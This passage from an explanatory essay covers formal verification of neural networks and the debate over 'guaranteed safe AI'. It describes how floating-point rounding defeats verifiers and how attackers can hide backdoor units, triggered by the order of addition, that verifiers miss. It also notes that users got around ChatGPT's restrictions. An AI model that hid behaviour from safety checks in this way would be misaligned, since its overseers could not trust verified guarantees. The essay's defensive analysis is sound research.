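The proof also has to describe the network that the machine runs, including its rounding errors. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers keeps 24 significant binary digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

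A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. The order of the additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and it can change from one run to the next.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to defeat MIPVerify, a verifier that tries to prove that small changes to an image never alter a network's classification.

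1. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove this.
2. They searched for the changed image that came closest to a different classification.
3. They made random changes to that image, on the scale of a ten-millionth, until the running network misclassified it.

A test of 64 images on five ways of computing the same network found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases, so a proof with no margin for rounding can be false. The images were deliberately constructed to be borderline, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of verified decisions are wrong.

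*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how an attacker who supplies the network can build in units whose output depends on the order of addition. One such unit sums 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. Added in that order, they give 512. If the machine starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which switches on a hidden part of the network.

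Another of their networks classified 98.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11 percent when the same processor handled them one by one. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the tool that leads the annual competition. Each missed at least two of the four types of backdoor.

The order of addition matters even for the exact check that runs the network once per state. A program that evaluates thousands of states in one batch may add numbers in a different order than the robot's computer, which evaluates one state at a time, and so may get a different top action. The simplest precaution is to run the check on the same hardware and software as the robot, with the same batch size and a fixed order of operations.

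If the order of addition can vary, the proof must allow for rounding error. Adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, gives an error of at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. When the network's two best scores differ by less than the total error, the engineer can draw the arrows for both actions, though this may cause false alarms. For the unit with 512 ones, the bound is above 1,000, so a verifier that used it would have to consider the hidden behaviour.

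This margin covers only reordered sums. Jia and Rinard warn that faster ways to compute a layer, or lower-precision hardware, either void the guarantee or require a new analysis. They also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps that are coarse enough for rounding the result to remove every error. Newer work such as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the arithmetic that programs actually perform.

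Retraining voids the proof, because new weights make a new policy, and even one more training step could change them. Compressing the network or switching to a supplier's updated version also voids it.

The engineer then has to repeat the check, which took under five seconds for the taxi network but would take 43 days on a single processor for the greyscale braking system. An old inductive invariant can shorten the work if it still holds, because the engineer only has to prove again that no transition leaves it. A shield needs no new proof because its guarantee does not depend on the network's weights.

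### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want developers of powerful AI systems to supply certificates of this general kind. In their scheme, called guaranteed safe AI, a verifier shows that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The verifier may prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, or it may bound the probability of harm.

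They argue mainly that testing can't give enough confidence. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its restrictions within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as new drugs are.

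Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing. Engineers had formally checked the rover's software for internal bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

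He thinks the harms that people fear most from AI are even harder to rule out by proof. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effect on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Someone modelling the effects of misinformation wouldn't know whose minds to include, because anyone might read a chatbot's answer. And if a machine came with a proof, its buyer would still need to establish that the proof describes that particular machine, down to the wiring.

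The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is equally doubtful about biology. He welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone is a weak objection, since checking a single decision of a ReLU network is also NP-complete and tools do it routinely.

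One reader of Dickson's essay objects that it attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make in their paper. They mention machines that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens, and that proof requires a list of sequences but no simulated body. The correction is fair, though such a list would miss a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

Steve Omohundro, one of the 17, answers in the LessWrong discussion that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He adds that physicists already have complete equations for everything in ordinary life. Other participants doubt that this helps, because nobody can derive even the freezing of water from those equations without also using measurements. Omohundro also describes the goal of protecting software, hardware and cryptography against attacks by AI, which is narrower than proving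 that an AI behaves well.

To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. The first answer is strong, but the second overlooks a difference between planning and proving. A plan works if the model is right about the events the planner brings about, while a proof that the policy never reaches an unsafe state needs the model to be right about every transition the policy might cause.

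Dickson agreed that AI was likely to help with proving theorems, but he doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification before it became superhuman. He was right about theorem proving. Omohundro reported in 2024 that experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 went well beyond that. But a better prover still doesn't reveal arrows missing from the model or determine what counts as harm.

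The programme's largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research agency. It originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals against a model. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

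The money went into tools for writing and checking proofs. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis, that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. A precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter.

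This brings the two sides closer, because Dickson also expects proofs to work for software. They still disagree about how far the method can spread beyond software. Ammann hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices, and expects people to spend less effort on proofs and more on auditing the specifications and assumptions behind them.
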